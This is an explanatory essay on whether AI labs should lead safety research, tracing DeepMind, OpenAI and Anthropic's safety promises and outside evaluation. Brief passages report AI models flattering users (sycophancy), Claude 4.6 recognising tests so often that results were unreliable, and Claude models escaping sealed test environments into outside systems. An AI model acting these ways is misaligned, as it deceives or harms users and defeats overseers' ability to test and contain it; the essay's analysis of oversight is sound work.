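# Should AI labs lead AI safety research? Founders, companies and universities

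## What counts as AI safety research, and who does it?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or systems pursuing aims their makers never intended. Many people in the field work for the companies whose products they study, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable AI systems in the world. Universities, nonprofits and governments also do this research, sometimes with the companies' money and often with only the access the companies choose to give. People in the field disagree about whether this division of labour is sensible and whether anyone should expect the founders of such companies to lead the work.

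### Labs, models and weights

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Narrow AI does one thing, such as playing chess. People in the industry call a company that trains general-purpose models an AI lab, or just a lab. The name is a little misleading, since *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, describes these companies as businesses with profit motives and deep ties to some of the wealthiest corporations on the planet. There are few labs because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

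A model is a network of simple processing units, arranged in layers and joined by a very large number of connections. During training, the lab feeds the network billions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network gets something wrong. These strengths are recorded as numbers called weights. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the lab refines the model, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Safety research exists largely because engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, so they cannot tell from their own code what it will do.

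Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, alter it and inspect its internals, while an ordinary chatbot user can only type something in and read the reply. Labs usually keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to themselves, but some developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Researchers who also have a series of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, can see roughly when an unwanted behavior began, whereas the finished model shows only that the behavior exists.

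### What the research covers

The Singapore document came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so its definition of AI safety research is about as close to an agreed one as the field has. Bengio and colleagues limit AI safety research to technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and exclude AI policy. They include methods for assessing risk, building safe systems, controlling systems already in use, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a think tank's review of 61 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, uses a narrower definition that covers only work towards AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident.

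Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. One problem it addresses is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter its users or agree with them even when they are wrong. For example, if a user describes a plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine, a model that learned in training that people like agreement might call it a brave decision. An alignment researcher tries to change the training so that the model gives the answer the user needs. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report* that alignment can refer to the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, and these can conflict. A chatbot that keeps people talking may benefit the company that sells it but not its users.

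Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, to find out why it behaves as it does. In a network that processes images, the early layers might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine to pick out faces. These detectors emerge from training rather than being built by hand, so researchers have to look inside the network to find them. Labs now have practical uses for this. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, and one of them, the company Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI has offered its assessors resources that include checkpoints.

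An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, used to judge its risks. In one popular evaluation, models attempt software tasks that take human professionals seconds, minutes or hours, and the testers record how reliably the models finish them. Other evaluations measure danger more directly, such as whether a model could give substantial help to someone planning a cyberattack. The tests themselves also need research, because models have begun to detect when they are being tested. The Singapore document, by Bengio and colleagues, describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model's output referred to being in a test so often that Apollo did not think the results could offer reliable evidence of alignment.

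A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. A simple example is a filter that blocks harmful requests, such as those for instructions for building a weapon, and any harmful answers the model still produces. A lab can keep the filter on while the model runs on computers the lab controls, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

Safety research overlaps with ordinary product work. Rewarding a model for answers people prefer makes it less likely to abuse its users and easier to sell. When IAPS assessed which kinds of safety research companies have reason to pursue, one of its criteria was how much each kind would make their products more useful. Any figure for how much safety research a lab does therefore depends on how much of this overlapping work it includes.

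### Five kinds of body

Labs are one of five kinds of organization that do or fund AI safety research. Academic groups are another kind, made up of researchers who work for a university, regardless of who funds their projects. One example is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

Nonprofits do a good deal of the testing. METR evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research works on safety at roughly a company's pace without needing to make a profit. The UK AI Security Institute is a prominent government institute. It reports in *The Alignment Project* that it has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to top models. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

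Philanthropic funders mostly do no research themselves, but they strongly influence who can. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with the arrival of transformative AI. Schmidt Sciences is another such funder.

Commercial firms like Goodfire don't fit this scheme. They are not labs, because they do not train general-purpose models to sell, and they fit none of the other four headings. People also often move between types of organization. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, out of which METR grew, and then became head of safety at the US government's institute. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from labs. When safety research is described as independent, it helps to know which organizations it is independent of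 and since when.

### How the work moved into companies

AI safety research began mostly outside industry and universities. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit, and wrote about dangers such as a machine that keeps improving itself. A 2003 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised a thought experiment about an AI that sacrifices everything else to its only goal, making paperclips. From 2005 he directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. Most academics paid little attention. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they regarded alignment as "very fringe".

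DeepMind gave people with these worries a new place to work. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis met in 2009 as researchers at University College London, and in 2010 they founded the company with Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can match people at almost any kind of mental work, and they made promises about safety early on. In a 2023 profile, TIME described Legg as the leader of DeepMind's technical safety team for AGI, which was trying to ensure that powerful systems would behave as their creators intend. He also talked to job applicants about the risks, partly to see how they reacted, and said many of them found such talk completely crazy. In the early 2010s, a company like DeepMind could give people the freedom to study alignment or interpretability, with more money and prestige than a university could offer.

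UC Berkeley opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, who is known for his AI textbook. The Open Philanthropy Project gave $5,555,550 over five years to support the launch (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). Russell thought it would probably be a disaster for designers to specify a robot's values themselves. In a statement quoted in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn*, he proposed that robots should observe people and learn from them. A few academics could do this kind of alignment research with modest equipment.

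The equipment has since become more expensive. That entire five-year grant is a small fraction of what a lab now spends to develop one leading system, and labs keep most of those systems closed to outsiders. OpenAI and later Anthropic built their own safety teams, and Transformer reports that the work now increasingly happens inside AI companies, or at nonprofits that are richer and quicker than universities. Students are still interested. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in alignment, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, says that academia is "not hurting for students". But many academics feel they lack access to the models that matter most.

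### What "leading" can mean

The claim that labs lead safety research, or should, can mean at least four things: that they do the research, choose the questions, pay for the work, or judge whether the results are good enough to go ahead, usually with training or releasing a model. Arguments about labs often shift from one of these meanings to another. For example, labs have the best models, which is a decent reason for them to run experiments on those models but doesn't justify letting them decide whether the results are reassuring.

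The Alignment Project shows how separate funding can be from the other roles in safety research. The UK AI Security Institute created this fund in 2025 for alignment research around the world, and the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The list of backers published with the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also includes Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and an Australian government institute. OpenAI announced its contribution of $7.5 million on 19 February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). That was about £5.6 million, or roughly a fifth of the fund.

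OpenAI says it has no say in which projects that fifth pays for. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the money as funding more of the proposals that had already passed expert review. The UK institute runs the selection, and an advisory board that includes Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser leads the project. Researchers in fields from complexity theory to cognitive science propose the work and carry it out. The fund gives them no power to decide whether OpenAI releases its next model. This account of the selection comes from OpenAI, and the people running a fund have some reason to please a donor who might give again. Still, OpenAI is paying for safety research that it does not carry out and apparently does not choose.

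Labs still mostly judge the safety of their own models. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated their plans for managing risks as they build more capable models. The companies write these plans themselves, and most such commitments remain voluntary. Anthropic recently gave six outside researchers from METR employee-level access, and they will publish their own assessments of its risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can therefore assess models it did not help build, but nothing in the reported terms allows it to stop a release.

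Which of these roles a lab should hold depends a good deal on conflicts of interest. A researcher or funder has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose by what the research finds, though they may still report honestly. Anthropic, for example, has named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If Accenture's evaluators find something alarming, their employer could lose a client and a business partner. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess.

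A lab's own safety staff are in a similar position whenever a finding might delay a launch. But the definition also covers more than the companies. A nonprofit has something to lose from reassuring findings if its donors give because they fear AI. Transformer's article on how heavily the field relies on a small circle of donors discloses that one of them, Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's primary funder.

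## What did the founders of AI labs promise on safety, and what came of it?

Shane Legg set out a plan for AI safety in a 2009 blog post, about a year before he co-founded DeepMind. In it, he disagreed with the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky had started. As Legg understood it, the nonprofit thought building AGI was so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, had any hope of a safe result. Legg compared this to betting on a single, heavily constrained horse, and he expected the approach to fail.

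He preferred something like a venture capital firm. A parent organisation would back several promising teams, drop the ones that made no progress and pick up new teams with new ideas. People would develop general ideas about AGI safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the priority would be to make its design as safe as possible.

On Halloween 2009, Legg gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) is mostly about the last of the 43 slides, where Legg described how he thought the world might look in the early 2020s. Legg was more explicit about the danger in a written questionnaire in 2011. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of badly made human-level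 AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also gave even odds that human-level AI would exist by 2028.

In the questionnaire, Legg was asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. He said this was a chicken-and-egg problem because researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so an abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky. He also worried that by the time mainstream researchers took the risk seriously, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

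Legg's plan works only if someone can recognise serious progress and has the authority to change what everyone is working on, possibly just when the work is most valuable to its owner. Much of DeepMind's later history is about who would have that authority.

The founders did control hiring and the early research agenda. Legg raised the risks with job applicants and built up a safety team. In 2017, he and others at DeepMind worked with OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, on training a system from human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated figure and chose the one closer to what they wanted. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the researchers used its predictions as the reward for training the figure. After about 900 comparisons, the figure could do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula. Labs later used the basic method to turn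 language models into products such as ChatGPT. The 2017 research was roughly the background safety work that Legg had described in 2009, and it also helped start the commercial race.

### The board that came with the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As conditions of the sale, DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board and a commitment that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. The public learned of the board through a leak to the news site The Information, which reported it in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014).

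DeepMind's founders seem to have given up money for an ethics board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the company, said that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer was not the highest, and that DeepMind chose Google partly because it promised the board. In The Guardian's 2017 article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, he says he was not privy to the details of the negotiations. But he had no obvious reason to flatter Google, and turning down a higher offer is decent evidence that the founders were serious about the board.

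In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in the Economist's magazine 1843 that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. On paper this was much stronger than an advisory committee, but it depended on the board existing, meeting and being willing to oppose Google. The agreement also covered a technology that nobody had yet built, so Google could neglect the board for years without anyone being able to point to an AGI that it had wrongly kept.

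DeepMind's oversight board met once, at SpaceX in 2015, according to *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind based on extensive interviews with Hassabis. Elon Musk, a board member who runs SpaceX and had invested in DeepMind, hosted the meeting. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk reports that Musk thought the board was a sham. That December, Musk co-founded OpenAI, a competitor to DeepMind, which is one reason Google might not have wanted a second meeting.

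In January 2016 a reporter asked Hassabis whether DeepMind would publish anything about the board. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he said. He added that the board was internal, discussed confidential matters and was at that stage meant to educate its members about the issues. If Mallaby is right that the board met only once, Hassabis probably overstated its progress. His reply was the only on-the-record answer The Guardian got in three years of asking. DeepMind would not say who was on the board, what they discussed or whether they had officially met.

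A DeepMind spokesperson said in 2017 that the company wanted experts from outside AI, and that bringing them up to speed took a lot of time. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher, argued that because the board was meant for long-term issues, doing it well mattered more than doing it quickly. His argument was reasonable after three years, but it became less so as more years passed and nobody reported another meeting.

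DeepMind had more success with a smaller panel that needed less from Google. It set up the panel to review its health projects, including its partnerships with NHS hospitals, and the members first met in June 2016. Mustafa Suleyman said that the company would not pay them and that they could speak publicly about what they found. They planned to meet four times a year and issue an annual statement. *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, a first-person account from the University of Cambridge by someone who worked with the panel, describes it as an ambitious attempt to do more than the law required. The account also says that DeepMind expected criticism because people were rightly concerned about Google getting even more data.

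That panel did not last either. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reported that Google took over the health work and disbanded the panel in 2019. Google cancelled another outside council on AI the same month. The reviewers had published their findings while the panel existed, which the main board never did. Although they were independent, they had no power over whether the panel continued.

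The military commitment lasted longer. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that passage in February 2025. In April 2026 Google made a deal that allows the Pentagon to use its technology, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). DeepMind's founders had won the original commitment when they could still refuse to sell to Google. The employees who objected twelve years later could resign, but Google needed them less than it had once needed DeepMind.

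### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get a stronger arrangement. When Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, DeepMind had an opening to become a more separate business. The talks were code-named Project Mario. Mallaby describes a proposed nine-member board, for which DeepMind and Alphabet would each choose three members and the other three would be independent.

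Alphabet and DeepMind would each have had three of the nine votes, so either would have needed at least two of the independent members for a majority. If the two companies disagreed about whether to release a dangerous system, the independent members, who worked for neither, would have decided. This would have answered the question that Legg's plan left open, at least if the independent members understood the technology well enough to judge and Alphabet could not stop paying.

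DeepMind's founders also considered a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought a single corporate entity shouldn't control AI this powerful, according to people familiar with the plans. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes the Wall Street Journal story that reported this in May 2021. That April, Hassabis had told staff on a video call that negotiations for more autonomy had ended, and that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

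Suleyman, who had left DeepMind for Google by then, was on this board, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was due to join it, so DeepMind's people had some say. But the owner's executives held most of the seats, which is close to the opposite of the nine-member plan.

Alphabet's reasons were probably commercial. According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, regarded AI as key to the company's future, and Alphabet had invested billions of dollars in it. In 2019 alone, DeepMind lost £477 million and its parent waived a debt of £1.1 billion. A company that spends this much will usually want to decide what happens to the results. The founders had valuable knowledge and could threaten to leave, but they would have faced the same problem at any other company with enough money and chips.

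Competition then further reduced DeepMind's separation from Google. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. In a memo published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis told staff that the merger would accelerate progress and help them develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly". He became head of a much larger organisation, which also had to supply AI for Google's products. Insiders later described him as deeply frustrated by the push to commercialise AI and said he had considered leaving before the merger, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*. In a 2025 interview he said that if it had been up to him, he would have kept AI in the lab for longer and done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting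 protein structures.

### What Legg and Hassabis do now

Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, still works on safety. The company said in April 2025 that he leads its AGI Safety Council, which analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. The council works with an internal review group that Ibrahim co-chairs. Legg's role is unusually close to what he described in 2009, with the important difference that other people decide when a system is ready to release.

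Hassabis moved further from those decisions in August 2026. He gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, where he is to work on AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. He told staff he believed AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity, according to Fortune (2026). He also said he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and reports to Pichai.

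It is unclear how much influence Hassabis will keep. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* reported that Pichai wrote in a memo that the two had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could focus fully on "actively shaping the future of AGI". That could involve a lot of safety work or hardly any. Fortune (2026) later reported that employees in London asked whether this was a promotion or a demotion, and whether he would have real influence over DeepMind's direction.

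Kavukcuoglu's statement stressed speed. He said the mission to build AI responsibly did not change, and then that "we must operate with absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google had reason to hurry because its next large model was months behind schedule and several top researchers had left for other labs. Under such pressure, somebody may have to argue for a delay. The two founders still at the company can advise a delay in their new roles but, as far as anyone has announced, cannot order one.

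### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

OpenAI's founders started it as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because some of them did not trust Google with AGI. OpenAI made its clearest promise about safety research in July 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran alignment research, announced a team called Superalignment. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

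The words "to date" limited the pledge to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, however much it bought afterwards. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 later, the team's 20 units would fall to 2% of the total. OpenAI also did not say publicly how quickly the team would get its share, so an outsider could not have checked in any given month whether the company was keeping its word. No contract or independent body bound OpenAI to the pledge, and the same executives allocated chips to both the team and products.

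The team did produce research. In December 2023 it published an experiment on how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system, a problem humans would face with a much smarter AI. The researchers could not test this with a superhuman model, so they used a small model, about as capable as GPT-2 from 2019, as the supervisor. It labeled examples, and they trained the far stronger GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. With their best method, the trained GPT-4 performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was better than its supervisor but well below its original ability. The result is useful, and the experiment also shows why the team wanted so much computing power, since such work requires training large models repeatedly.

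In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. That month the journalist Jeremy Kahn, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never delivered the 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. These sources may have had grievances, but their account fits what Leike said under his own name. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and another co-founder, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

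Sutskever was more polite when he left, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. A month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which was to have a single product and a business model that would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. It seems he had found such pressure to be a problem, although he did not say this about OpenAI directly.

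Sutskever had a vote on a board with legal power over his company, which DeepMind's founders never got. In November 2023 he and three other directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Sutskever, who had by then signed the letter, lost his seat on the board. He said in a 2025 deposition that he had written the directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, so the dismissal was not a simple test of whether a board can stop unsafe work.

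The directors had the formal authority to act, but the employees could go to work elsewhere, and many of them held shares that were about to become very valuable. Under Project Mario, a board of nine at DeepMind would have faced a similar problem. If its independent members had blocked a product that Alphabet badly wanted, Alphabet could have cut DeepMind's budget or hired its researchers into another part of Google.

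OpenAI's 20% pledge was unenforceable, but the company has since made a safety commitment that state officials can enforce. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a safety committee led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter could halt a release. This gives the final say on safety to someone who did not found the company.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

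Anthropic is the best argument for having founders lead safety work themselves. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Chris Olah, a co-founder who did much to establish interpretability as a field, has led that work at Anthropic since the start. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, has been its Responsible Scaling Officer since 2024, which makes him responsible for carrying out the company's main safety policy.

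Anthropic published the first version of that policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company took the idea of levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. When a model's abilities passed certain thresholds, for instance by making it much easier to build a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to tighten its security and safeguards. If it became able to build more powerful models before it could make them safe, it would pause. This was close to Legg's 2009 plan, but it replaced the vague idea of serious progress with thresholds that people could test for.

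Anthropic mostly enforced its safety policy itself. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the directors and whose members hold no shares in the company. Outsiders could read the policy and criticize it. From January 2026, a California law also required large developers to publish such plans and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the law lets a company revise its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

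The third version of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In place of that promise, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Explaining the change to TIME, Kaplan said that it did not make sense for Anthropic to make commitments on its own while its competitors were racing ahead, and that stopping would not have helped anyone. The argument has merit, because if the most careful lab stops and the others don't, the others will keep advancing the frontier and the careful lab will lose the models that its safety researchers need. Its weakness is that Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause is easy to keep when the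 safeguards are comfortably ahead of the models, so it is valuable only if it holds when pausing is hard.

The new condition also means that the promise constrains Anthropic very little. A lab is most tempted to cut corners when a competitor is close behind or ahead, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop in that situation. If it has a long lead, a pause would do little harm to its position, and it might have paused anyway.

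Anthropic's founders were still in charge when the company rewrote its policy, and the officer responsible for the policy defended the rewrite himself. No parent company had imposed the change, whereas Google had ended the talks with DeepMind. Anthropic's founders had kept control of hiring, the research agenda and the company's structure, which is nearly everything Hassabis and Legg had wanted, but they could not control what other labs did. In 2011 Legg had worried about an arms race among panicked companies and governments. Anthropic's founders faced a more deliberate version of that race, and by September 2026 Amodei was calling for the industry to coordinate on its pace and pledging that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators.

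## Should the people who build general-purpose AI be expected to lead the work on its safety?

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all made promises about safety, and they lost or gave up part of what they had promised. But whether founders keep their promises doesn't settle whether it made sense to expect so much of them. The arguments on both sides combine a moral claim with a factual one, and they often fail on the factual claim.

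### Whoever creates the risk should reduce it

The simplest argument for expecting AI developers to lead safety work is that anyone who profits from exposing others to a serious danger has a responsibility to reduce it. People who build general-purpose AI expose others to such a danger. Most people would accept the same reasoning for a factory that pollutes a river.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, comes close to this argument. He writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and of the societies that govern it, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. For example, whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well they are tested by the developer. The argument depends on this, because if the odds were fixed, builders might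 owe the world compensation or a decision not to build, but safety research would not help.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Amodei has to believe this to justify Anthropic's strategy, which the company calls a race to the top. Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers will push other labs to adopt them. To do so it also builds leading models, which encourages the other labs to build faster. thezvi considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think they justify speeding up the other labs. If he is right, builders' duty to the public to slow down comes before their duty to do research. Amodei has moved some way towards this view. In September 2026 he called for labs to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up, according to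 Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

A developer can also be responsible for safety work without doing it itself. A factory owner who pollutes a river can pay another firm to clean it, and few people would want the owner to certify that the water is safe to drink.

### Only the builders can change the model

A safety finding makes a model safer only if someone acts on it, by retraining the model, adding a safeguard or holding back a release. When a lab keeps its model's weights private, only the lab can do these things, so it has to take part however good the outside researchers are. With open-weight models, other people can also retrain the model or add safeguards, although nobody can recall the copies already released.

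Jade Leung made a broader case in a 2018 talk, published as *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019). Her subject was the rules and institutions that steer AI, but much of her reasoning also applies to safety research. She argued that labs have the experts and see new developments as they happen, while governments write laws that soon go out of date. Her example was companies that make DNA to order, which began screening customers' orders for signs of malicious use without any law requiring it. A couple of years later, the US government made this its policy.

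Leung did not think companies were enough. They cannot pass laws, and she said an outside organisation is often needed to check whether they keep their commitments. She also expected some companies to care a lot about safety and others to ignore it without consequences.

Labs are also partly responsible for outsiders' lack of knowledge about their models, which makes outsiders look less qualified. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who demonstrates a flaw risks a ban or even legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbor" that would legally protect people who test AI systems in good faith. A lab that forbids outsiders to test its model cannot fairly use their lack of knowledge about it as a reason why the lab should lead.

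### What a founder can command

Safety research needs skilled people and a lot of computing power, often at the same time as product development does. Someone with authority over both safety and product work has to decide how to divide them, and in a young company that is usually a founder. On this argument, founders should lead safety research because a head of safety without that authority can only request staff and computing power.

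In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who had criticised a draft bill from Anthropic, questioned what kind of company it was. Amodei offered his own record as evidence, listing costly decisions that included aggressive filters on biology, a delay to the model Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks circumstances forced the company to make several of them.

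A founder may also influence other companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes this approach but points out that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want the job.

A founder who can assign staff and chips to safety work can also assign them to the next model. Calvin's list includes examples of founders using this authority to advance AI development, such as deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and the end of the promise to pause.

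The argument therefore depends on the founder still having authority, and wanting to use it, when safety becomes expensive. Hassabis and Legg apparently no longer have that authority, so it would be unreasonable to blame them for not ordering a delay.

A founder who loses control still has duties, because he knows things that few outsiders do. He can tell the board and the public what he thinks is unsafe, refuse to vouch for a release, and leave if staying would look like approval. These duties are stronger the more he knows. Someone who has warned for years that AGI could be catastrophic cannot easily claim later that he did not see the danger.

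A founder is also responsible for how he lost control, because anyone who sells a company, or raises billions for it, can foresee that the new owners will want a say. DeepMind's founders foresaw this, so they bargained for an ethics board before the sale. Anthropic may soon face a similar problem. It had filed to go public by October 2026, according to thezvi, and new shareholders may not share Amodei's views on safety.

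A founder's sincerity is a good reason to believe what he says he intends to do, but it is weak evidence of what his company will do once other people can outvote him. Sincerity is also hard for outsiders to judge. Amodei observed that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every decision on his list.

### Who gains from a reassuring answer

A lab gains when research finds that its model is safe, because it can then release and sell it. Even honest people tend to look less hard for evidence against an answer they would gain from, so the public should not rely on a lab's verdict about its own model.

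Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Several of the team have an interest too, because they work for organisations that assess AI models and might get more work if labs took their advice. But Amodei has conceded much of their point. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

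Anthropic's response to a set of incidents in 2026 shows how this can happen without anyone lying. Tom's Guide reported that Claude models got out of test environments that were supposed to be sealed and into the real systems of outside organisations. According to Calvin, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and it later walked the letter back. Anthropic's staff may well have believed this explanation, but it was also the more comfortable one for a company that sells Claude.

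Leung replied that the pursuit of profit can favour safety, even if companies are not kind. A firm that neglects safety may provoke strict regulation and lose customers or employees, and no company can make a profit if the markets it sells in collapse. This argument is plausible where harm would come quickly and people would trace it to the lab. It is much weaker where the harm would come years later, or where managers think a competitor would cause it anyway. A firm can also get some of the same rewards by only looking safe, often with less effort.

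The factual premise is that labs' interests change what they study, find or publish by enough to matter. General suspicion of companies does not establish this.

### Building and finding faults

Engineers who test their own system tend to look for the failures they have already thought of. The worst failures may involve subjects they know little about, such as virology or professional hacking. So skill at building a model is a poor reason to rely mainly on its builders to find its faults. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside evaluators as bringing specialised knowledge and new ways to probe a model.

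This argument depends on somebody else having the skill the builders lack, which is only partly true. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize test results beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that adding tools or several interacting agents makes the results vary more.

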